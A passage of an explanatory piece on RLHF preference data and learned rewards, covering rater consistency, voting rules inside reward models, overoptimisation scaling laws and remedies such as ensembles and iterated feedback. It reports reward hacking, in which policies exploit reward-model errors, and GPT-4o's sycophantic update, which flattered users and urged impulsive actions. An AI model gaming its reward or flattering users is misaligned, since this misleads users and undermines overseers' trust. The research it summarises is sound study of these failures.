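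To measure the effect, the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was systematic, so it did not cancel out as random noise would. The result doesn't show which verdicts were right, though, and some close majorities would change whenever a panel loses members. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better than the other, as in many comparisons.

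### What an agreement rate can tell you

Developers commonly check their data by having several people judge the same pair. Two people who guessed would agree 50% of the time. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and people in a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed with each other about 77% of the time. In work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their raters 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues agreed with their raters on only about 63% of conversations with an assistant.

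The researchers on the summary project agreed with one another no more often than with the contractors they had hired, so carelessness among the contractors probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But the agreement rate alone doesn't identify the cause, because at least three quite different situations would produce a rate of 73%.

| Situation | How often a rater would give the same answer twice |
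|---|---|
| Everyone has the same firm preferences but answers 32% of questions at random | 73% |
| Everyone is torn and picks the better option 84% of the time | 73% |
| Everyone is certain, but 84% of people prefer one option and 16% prefer the other | 100% |

In all three situations, the majority's choice wins 84% of comparisons, so the reward model learns exactly the same scores. This is fine in the first two, where the scores reflect what everyone prefers. In the third, the reward model treats the minority's firm opinion as noise. Developers can detect the difference by asking the same person again, so agreement between raters is much more informative when developers also know how consistent each rater is.

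### Judging the result or the decisions

When a task has several steps, the standard model assumes that raters compare the total reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a door, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2 points, so the standard model predicts that raters will be evenly split, although most people would surely choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

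Knox and colleagues base their prediction on regret, which here means how much the robot has lost by not acting as well as possible. If actions have certain results, it is

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

The robot that approaches the door ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The other ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Putting the difference into the same sigmoid function gives a 98% chance that a rater picks the approaching robot. The full definition of regret removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

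The researchers tested which model describes people better by asking online workers to compare clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. They first taught the workers what everything in the task was worth, such as a gain of 50 dollars for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, which let the researchers calculate what each model predicted. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these answers best, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing.

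Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still depended on how much the van's position had improved or worsened.

Rewards learned under the regret model generally led to better policies than those learned under the standard model. The standard model's policies at first did worse than acting at random, and the researchers collected extra comparisons specifically to help that model. One cause is that adding 2 points to every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length. But in the example with the door, the robot then gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it does best by never arriving.

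The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best possible behaviour, but Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that raters may not know what the best policy would do. In their model, raters add the reward in the clip to the reward they would expect later if the policy carried on in the same way. Like the regret model, this favours the robot that approaches the door, but raters need only extrapolate from what they have seen.

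*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers interpret their answers as judgements of reward. The mistake can be harmless because, according to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a policy that maximises the misinterpreted reward is still the best policy under the true reward. The distinction also disappears in most language model training, which treats a whole answer as a single step. It will matter more if developers start asking raters to compare parts of long conversations or of an agent's work.

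### Changing the raters instead of the model

Knox and colleagues changed the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse, using the same delivery task. They tested three ways of getting people to answer as a chosen model assumes:

- **Showing the numbers.** Some participants saw each clip's total reward or its regret while they compared clips. Their answers moved towards the corresponding model, even though nobody had told them to use the numbers. This was only a test of how far people could be influenced, because in a real task nobody knows the numbers.
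- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. Their answers also moved towards the model. Rewards learned from the regret-trained group led to good policies more often than those from an untrained group, but training people to use total reward did not bring this benefit.
- **Rewording the question.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions that pointed towards one model. This had some effect, but it was statistically significant only for certain models in certain settings.

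The training did not always carry over to a new task. In one test, participants learned with delivery vans and then judged clips of a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up rewards still did so, but the answers of those who had learned about regret fit the regret model no better than untrained people's answers did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning about regret and then a new task had tired them.

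Whether it is legitimate to train raters this way depends on what the training changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training changes only how people use their underlying reward to answer, and leaves the reward itself unchanged. This is a fair defence in their experiments, because they had taught every participant the reward. Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe a rater's reward, so it is hard to check that the training hasn't altered it.

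Some instructions clearly just explain the question, such as telling raters to judge decisions and disregard luck. But if developers tell raters that short summaries are better, the ratings no longer show what length the raters themselves prefer.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defends a stronger intervention, which is to build widely accepted rules of rational choice into the questioning. For example, if a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the system can record that they prefer A to C without asking. This saves questions and makes circular preferences impossible. But it also hides inconsistent answers, which can be a sign to developers that one score per summary is not enough.

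Developers can't avoid influencing raters completely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers once they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that developers should treat raters' answers as survey responses, because the design of the questions always has some effect.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

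All of this assumes that raters answer for themselves. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that the companies had caught "tons" of them.

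Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly.

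The article relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies said they had tried to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or picking the worst one.

The hidden use of AI is probably a greater danger to the data than sabotage. Saboteurs and careless raters mostly weaken the signal, while raters who consult the same chatbot all add its bias to the data. They also agree with one another more often, so their work looks better than honest work on the standard quality check. Some developers use AI judges deliberately, but they know which labels came from a model and can test them separately.

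### When a majority outvotes a stronger minority

Even careful, honest raters with stable preferences may want different things. For example, 60% of readers might slightly prefer summary A to summary B, while 40% strongly prefer B.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of readers | 6 | 5 |
| 40% of readers | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 3.6 | 7 |

If everyone picks the summary they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher, even though B's average value is almost twice A's. People would have given the same answers if the minority had cared as little as the majority, so no method could recover the averages from those answers.

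Noise in people's answers can help here. If both groups followed the Bradley–Terry model, readers with a one-point preference for A would pick it only 73% of the time, while the others would nearly always pick B. B would then win 56% of comparisons. How consistently people choose can help distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, but it barely separates strong preferences from very strong ones.

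Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains an assistant to advise school students on applying to college, and asks its users which replies they find helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This is a minor convenience for most users, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

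Income in this example is hidden context, which is anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Other examples are a rater's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context works like ordinary noise, with the same distribution for every option, the reward model still ranks the options by their average value. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context matters far more for some options than for others, as with the grants.

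### The voting rule inside the reward model

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, including through voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model, given unlimited answers about randomly selected pairs, applies one of these rules without anyone having chosen it. The model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

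The Borda count doesn't always agree with the majority. If 60% of raters rank three summaries in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest Borda count, even though most raters prefer A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored highest. The weak answers that happen to be in the dataset can therefore affect which good answer gets the top score.

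It also means raters can gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. One contractor among thousands has little influence, but an organised group of users giving feedback might have enough to change the result.

Pooled answers do preserve what everyone agrees on. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proved that if all raters rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, the reward model does too. However, once one group supplies more than a certain share of the answers (two-thirds in the example with three summaries), the reward model ranks everything as that group does. In a simulated running task, one group preferred a low speed and supplied ten times as many answers as the other raters. The reward model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but gave too much reward for that speed.

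### Other ways to combine or separate raters

One alternative is to ask how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical scores recovers the average value of each option, and in the example with 60% and 40% it would choose B. But raters use scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

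The classic argument for averaging people's preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that every person and the AI system follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The value the system gives to an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the values people give to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people's preferences are complete enough for this, or that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences without making a further moral judgement.

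One proposal is to choose the rule for combining people's answers to suit the question. Developers could let copyright holders veto a model's reproduction of their stories, even if most users would enjoy reading them. For judgements of harm, developers could give more weight to the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. When people disagree seriously, developers could even follow whoever objects most strongly. Each of these rules requires developers to decide who counts as affected, and giving a veto to the wrong people could block useful answers. Pooling everyone's answers also involves a choice about whose views count, though developers may make it without noticing.

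A more technical approach is to stop forcing all the answers into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each option a range of scores, which one version describes by an average μ and a spread s. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ, like the sigmoid, turns a number into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the chance is 92%. With spreads of 3, it falls to 59%. An ordinary reward model would treat the 59% as a sign that the two options were about equally good. The distributional model can learn from other comparisons that opinions about these options vary widely.

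The researchers tested the method on Bai and colleagues' comparisons without telling the model whether each one judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on helpfulness alone, 77% when they used harmlessness alone, and only 53% when they used both. The drop would have alerted a developer that the data mixed two kinds of judgement.

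They then tried prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
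| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each reply at the low end of its range penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. This made the distributional model less than half as likely to prefer the harmful reply, with no loss of helpfulness. However, the experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a policy with them.

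If developers record who gave each answer, they can model raters separately. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* learns a range of behaviours to match the raters' different goals, then trains a second policy to choose among these behaviours in a new task. Because each behaviour reflects some rater's preferences, and all the raters avoid danger, the combination tends to be safe. In simulations, this method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. When one group supplied most of the data, it was also affected much less than a single reward learned from everyone's pooled answers.

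Separate models would let an assistant give different answers to users with different tastes, but they wouldn't settle questions that need the same answer for everyone, such as whether to help someone harass a neighbour.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should not aim to satisfy preferences at all, an objection that better measurement and fairer voting would not resolve. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and their reasons for acting. A comparison records which option someone chose, but not the values or reasons behind the choice.

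People also don't always have a preference for a comparison to record. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the assistant that is trying to satisfy them. And a good assistant should not satisfy some preferences, such as a wish to hurt someone.

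Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train each system to meet standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help the undecided student understand the two careers without pretending to know which is better. It would respect the user's values, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

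More recent papers develop parts of this critique. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, there is no way to distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the focus on preferences to economic theory. It adds that current training methods, even those meant to represent a variety of values, treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

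The objection counts less against the training procedure than it may seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that raters for language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they personally want. Their choices are therefore already evidence about a standard. The researchers also accept that a learned reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

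*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that comparisons fail when people have no preference, but points out that the proposed alternative, standards for a role, can conflict in the same way. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a case where neither standard outweighs the other. The paper also predicts that preference data will remain important, partly because there is so much of it.

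*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as a target but argues against relying on negotiation, because a fair procedure may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. It proposes a fixed minimum that no system may violate, with plenty of room for different values above it. People would still disagree about what the minimum should contain, and the paper acknowledges that its own version would rule out many preferences people actually have.

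People's judgements seem unavoidable on any of these views. In an online discussion, Bridgers argues that if nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action by definition does not fit human values. Bridgers adds that people should probably do more than state preferences. The main practical lesson of the debate is that developers should decide which answers they want to train on before they collect any, because "Which reply do you like better?" and "Which reply is more honest?" can get different answers.

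### Checks a team can run

Most of the problems in this section are easier to detect if developers plan for them when they collect the data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks for these problems into preference datasets from the start. Each check catches only some faults.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again in a later session | Guessing, or no stable preference | Biases that the rater applies every time |
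| Include pairs with an obvious answer | Carelessness, misunderstanding and sabotage | Chatbot use, because a chatbot will usually get these right |
| Reverse the order of the options or reword the question | Effects of layout and wording | Different ideas of what "helpful" means |
| Compare two versions of an answer that differ only in tone or length | A shared bias for that feature | Any bias that nobody thought to test |
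| Calculate agreement separately for each topic | Subjects on which raters are split | The reason for the split |

Repeated questions also give a rough estimate of how often a rater guesses. If a rater has firm preferences but answers a fraction q of questions at random, they give the same answer twice with probability (1 + (1 − q)²)/2. A rater who repeats their answer 82% of the time is therefore guessing on about 20% of questions. The repeats should be far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember them, and they should include some easy pairs, because anyone may change their answer on a close one.

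Knox and colleagues used questions with known answers to test whether workers understood the delivery task. They discarded the answers of anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it.

Developers should look at who is left after they remove unreliable raters. In Ghafouri and colleagues' test, this step changed 18.6% of harm verdicts. If most of the people removed share a language or a background, the developers may have discarded a minority's reading of the question along with the unreliable answers.

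An overall agreement rate of 73% might combine 90% on factual questions with 55% on political ones. More answers from the same raters would add little on the factual questions. On the political ones, the developers first need to find out whether people understand the question differently or actually disagree. Asking a few raters to explain their choices is an easy way to start. Letting raters say they have no preference also helps. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know".

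A better interface can prevent some errors. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes several designs, including DxHF, which uses a language model to split two long answers into separate factual claims. It shows the claims side by side, links those on the same subject and fades the less relevant ones. This makes it easier to notice, for example, that two confidently written answers give different dates. The rater can switch back to the full text before choosing. But if the language model leaves out or distorts a claim, every rater who relies on the list will make the same mistake, so developers should compare some of the lists with the original answers.

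Another design, interactive groupwise comparison, is for robots and other systems that act. It arranges many attempts on a circular chart with similar ones close together, and the rater picks two groups to compare instead of two clips. A single choice then provides many comparisons between individual clips. This saves time if the attempts in each group are alike, but if a group contains one dangerous attempt among several good ones, choosing that group also labels the dangerous attempt as preferred.

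## When the learned reward is wrong

Careful raters and well-chosen questions make comparisons more reliable, but a reward model trained on those comparisons will still score some answers wrongly. Training then pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high. Researchers use the term "reward misspecification" for a mismatch between the reward that training maximises and what people want.

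### Where the error comes in

Suppose the assistant's summaries become twice as long as they need to be. Perhaps the raters were in a hurry and chose longer summaries because these looked thorough. The reward model would then predict the raters' choices well, but people with time to read the summaries closely would disagree with both the raters and the model.

The reward model can also generalise badly from good judgements. If raters chose longer summaries only when these contained more facts, the model may still learn to reward length itself. Developers can detect this by adding a sentence that adds no information to a summary and checking whether the score goes up even though raters like the padded version less.

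Training may instead have led the policy to produce outputs unlike any the raters judged. Among summaries of 20 to 40 words, the longer ones may be better, but comparisons between them give no evidence about summaries of 90 words. If this has happened, the reward model will still predict choices between old summaries accurately but do much worse on new ones from the current policy. The endless Pong rallies in the 2017 experiments arose similarly, because the reward model had learned only from early play.

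### Measuring overoptimisation

When training optimises a policy too strongly for a learned reward, the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracking true quality with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality.

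1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers to instructions. The researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, which gave them 100,000 comparisons.
2. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO.
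4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

The gold model's choices are correct by definition, so this design leaves out raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that in practice such mistakes also contribute to overoptimisation.

They measured how far they had pushed each policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Take an answer that scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write. It wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 16, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, while an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers gives

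KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 16, the divergence from the starting policy is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For the best of 1,000, it is only 5.9 nats.

Gao and colleagues described the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted two numbers to each curve: α, which sets how quickly the answers improve at the start, and β, which sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

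| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | d = α/β | d = exp(α/β) |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain then peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats). Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per answer, but 16 samples already give a gain of 0.99, so nearly all the samples go toward the last 0.26.

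For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats and the gain falls to zero at 148 nats. With β = 0.3, the peak would be at 106 nats. A small error in estimating β can therefore make a forecast of the peak badly wrong.

The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

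Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce a similar improvement, so a safe divergence limit for one method can't simply be used for the other.

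### Why the gain turns into a loss

Random errors in the scores can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the learned one. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality, because high scores tend to include positive errors. If the errors had a quarter of the variance of true quality, the expected figure would be 1.6 points.

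But errors like these never make the true reward fall, because a higher score still means a better answer on average, however small the real share is. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the policy starts giving answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where score and quality are less closely linked. This would also explain why β is smaller for a larger reward model, which may generalise better.

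### Have newer experiments confirmed the curves?

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general picture but only part of the formulas. The most direct follow-up is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assumed that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that a policy with a KL divergence of K cannot gain more than

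σ√(2K)

This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain rises roughly in proportion to d. For the best of 16 answers, the limit is 1.92σ, and even a perfect judge would gain only 1.77σ on average.

The number of comparisons, M, sets another limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. Even if every answer were relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise this limit only from 4.45σ to 5.39σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

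They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to ln M explained 99.0% and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The results for that model therefore hardly distinguish the two logarithmic formulas.

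Aouad and colleagues didn't refit α and β, and they reweighted or selected finished answers instead of training a policy. The evidence for the exact shape of the decline under reinforcement learning therefore still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

The rise and fall appears in many settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, there is at least one threshold beyond which further selection does harm. The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve for methods such as DPO.

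### Accurate scores and a terrible policy

A reward model can rank almost every pair of outputs correctly and still lead to a useless policy. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to write any of a million summaries, and the reward model ranks them all correctly except for one piece of nonsense, which it gives an enormous score. Only two in a million random pairs include the nonsense, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.9998%. Best-of-16 sampling would choose the nonsense about 16 times in a million, but a policy that maximised the score would write it every time.

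Wen and colleagues measure a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy within the same divergence, as a share of the range between the best and the worst. They found that the most informative test pairs depend on how developers use the reward model. Accuracy at telling excellent answers from middling ones better predicted the policy's results under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, while accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones was the better predictor for best-of-n sampling. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning would therefore benefit from including plenty of very good answers in the test set.

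A KL penalty partly protects against the nonsense summary, because an answer that starts out so unlikely needs a much higher score than the others before the policy writes it often. Whether this protection is enough depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a score of 1,000 turns up once in a billion answers and a score of a million once in 10^18, while ordinary answers score around zero. The policy could gain 10 points on average in either of these ways:

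| Change to the policy | Average gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Write answers scoring 1,000 in 1% of cases | 10 points | 0.15 nats |
| Write answers scoring a million in 0.001% of cases | 10 points | 0.0003 nats |

Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any average reward, however high, with almost no penalty. These policies use increasingly rare and extreme answers, while nearly all their answers stay the same. The proof doesn't show that training would find them. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats from the original model.

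They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty makes the answers better without limit. This can fail if the errors merely average zero. For example, if they occur only on mediocre answers, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, and weakening the penalty further stops producing excellent ones.

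Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that a model writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the answers with the largest scoring errors also tend to be bad.

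### Training a new policy on an old reward

A learned reward can work well for the policy trained alongside it but fail when used to train a new one. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Atari games when they froze a reward model and trained another agent on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later investigated the causes in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

The first experiment used a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and varied how long the policy practised between rounds of questions while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original policy better, but it made new policies trained on the finished reward worse. This is probably because a well-practised policy produces mostly clips of good running. Comparing those clips gives little information about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn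 first.

Their other test had two rooms and a true reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely went to the outer room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the learned reward there. A single reward network sometimes mistakenly gave places in the outer room a high reward, and some of the new policies earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same in both cases, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

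An earlier comparison in a simulated maze shows that learned rewards don't always fail in this way. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), new policies trained on two rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly, even though the policies trained alongside those rewards did reasonably well. New policies trained on a reward learned from preferences were nearly expert. All these tests used simple environments and simulated feedback, but developers should still train a fresh policy on a reward model and check the result before reusing the model, which is easy to do in other settings too.

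### Length and false confidence

Favouring long answers is one of the most common faults in the learned rewards of language models. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

A more recent study suggests that reward models can also be misled by other superficial changes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the models' weaknesses. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Results were much worse for some kinds of alteration. In the "hedge stripping" category, which concerns removing cautious wording, one model favoured the good answer only 21% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%.

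Larger models did not reliably do better. One with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared models of one design trained on the same data, whereas these eight came from different developers.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to look better to human evaluators without improving them. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions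 on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI explained that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

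Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and users' votes favour the flattering one by 3 points. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the votes have 10%, the honest reply is ahead by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.5 points. The flattering reply scores higher once the votes have more than 40% of the weight.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On this account, the votes were probably sincere, but a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it, not whether the advice served them well.

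OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, but this test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training, so it could easily miss the fault. OpenAI looked at the users' votes, their choices between replies and how they used the model, and they seemed to like it. Its other automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

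This explanation comes from the company, which called it an early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the votes, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

### Fresh comparisons

New judgements of the current policy's answers supply the data that the reward model lacks. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same distance d into k rounds of feedback would add β·d·ln k to the final true reward if each round worked equally well. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. They warned that this could hold only up to some number of rounds.

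Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of raters. After one round, the true score turned negative once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, although a little overoptimisation remained. For most methods, the improvement shrank after the third round.

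The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time from the version before preference training. Pooling the comparisons helped partly because it gave the reward model more data. Restarting helped because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when Wolf and colleagues continued training it, even with a better reward model.

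### Ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust an answer when their scores differ widely. Suppose three models score a piece of nonsense 15, 1 and 2, and a good summary 5, 5 and 6. The nonsense has the higher average, 6 to 5.3, but its lowest score is 1 and the summary's is 5, so training on the lowest score would favour the summary.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious ways of combining scores reduced overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Simple averaging is less reliable. It solved McKinney and colleagues' problem with the two rooms, but Wolf and colleagues saw no significant gain when they averaged the reward models from successive rounds instead of using the latest one. Using the lowest score worked considerably better when they increased the size of the reward models from 70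 to 160 million parameters.

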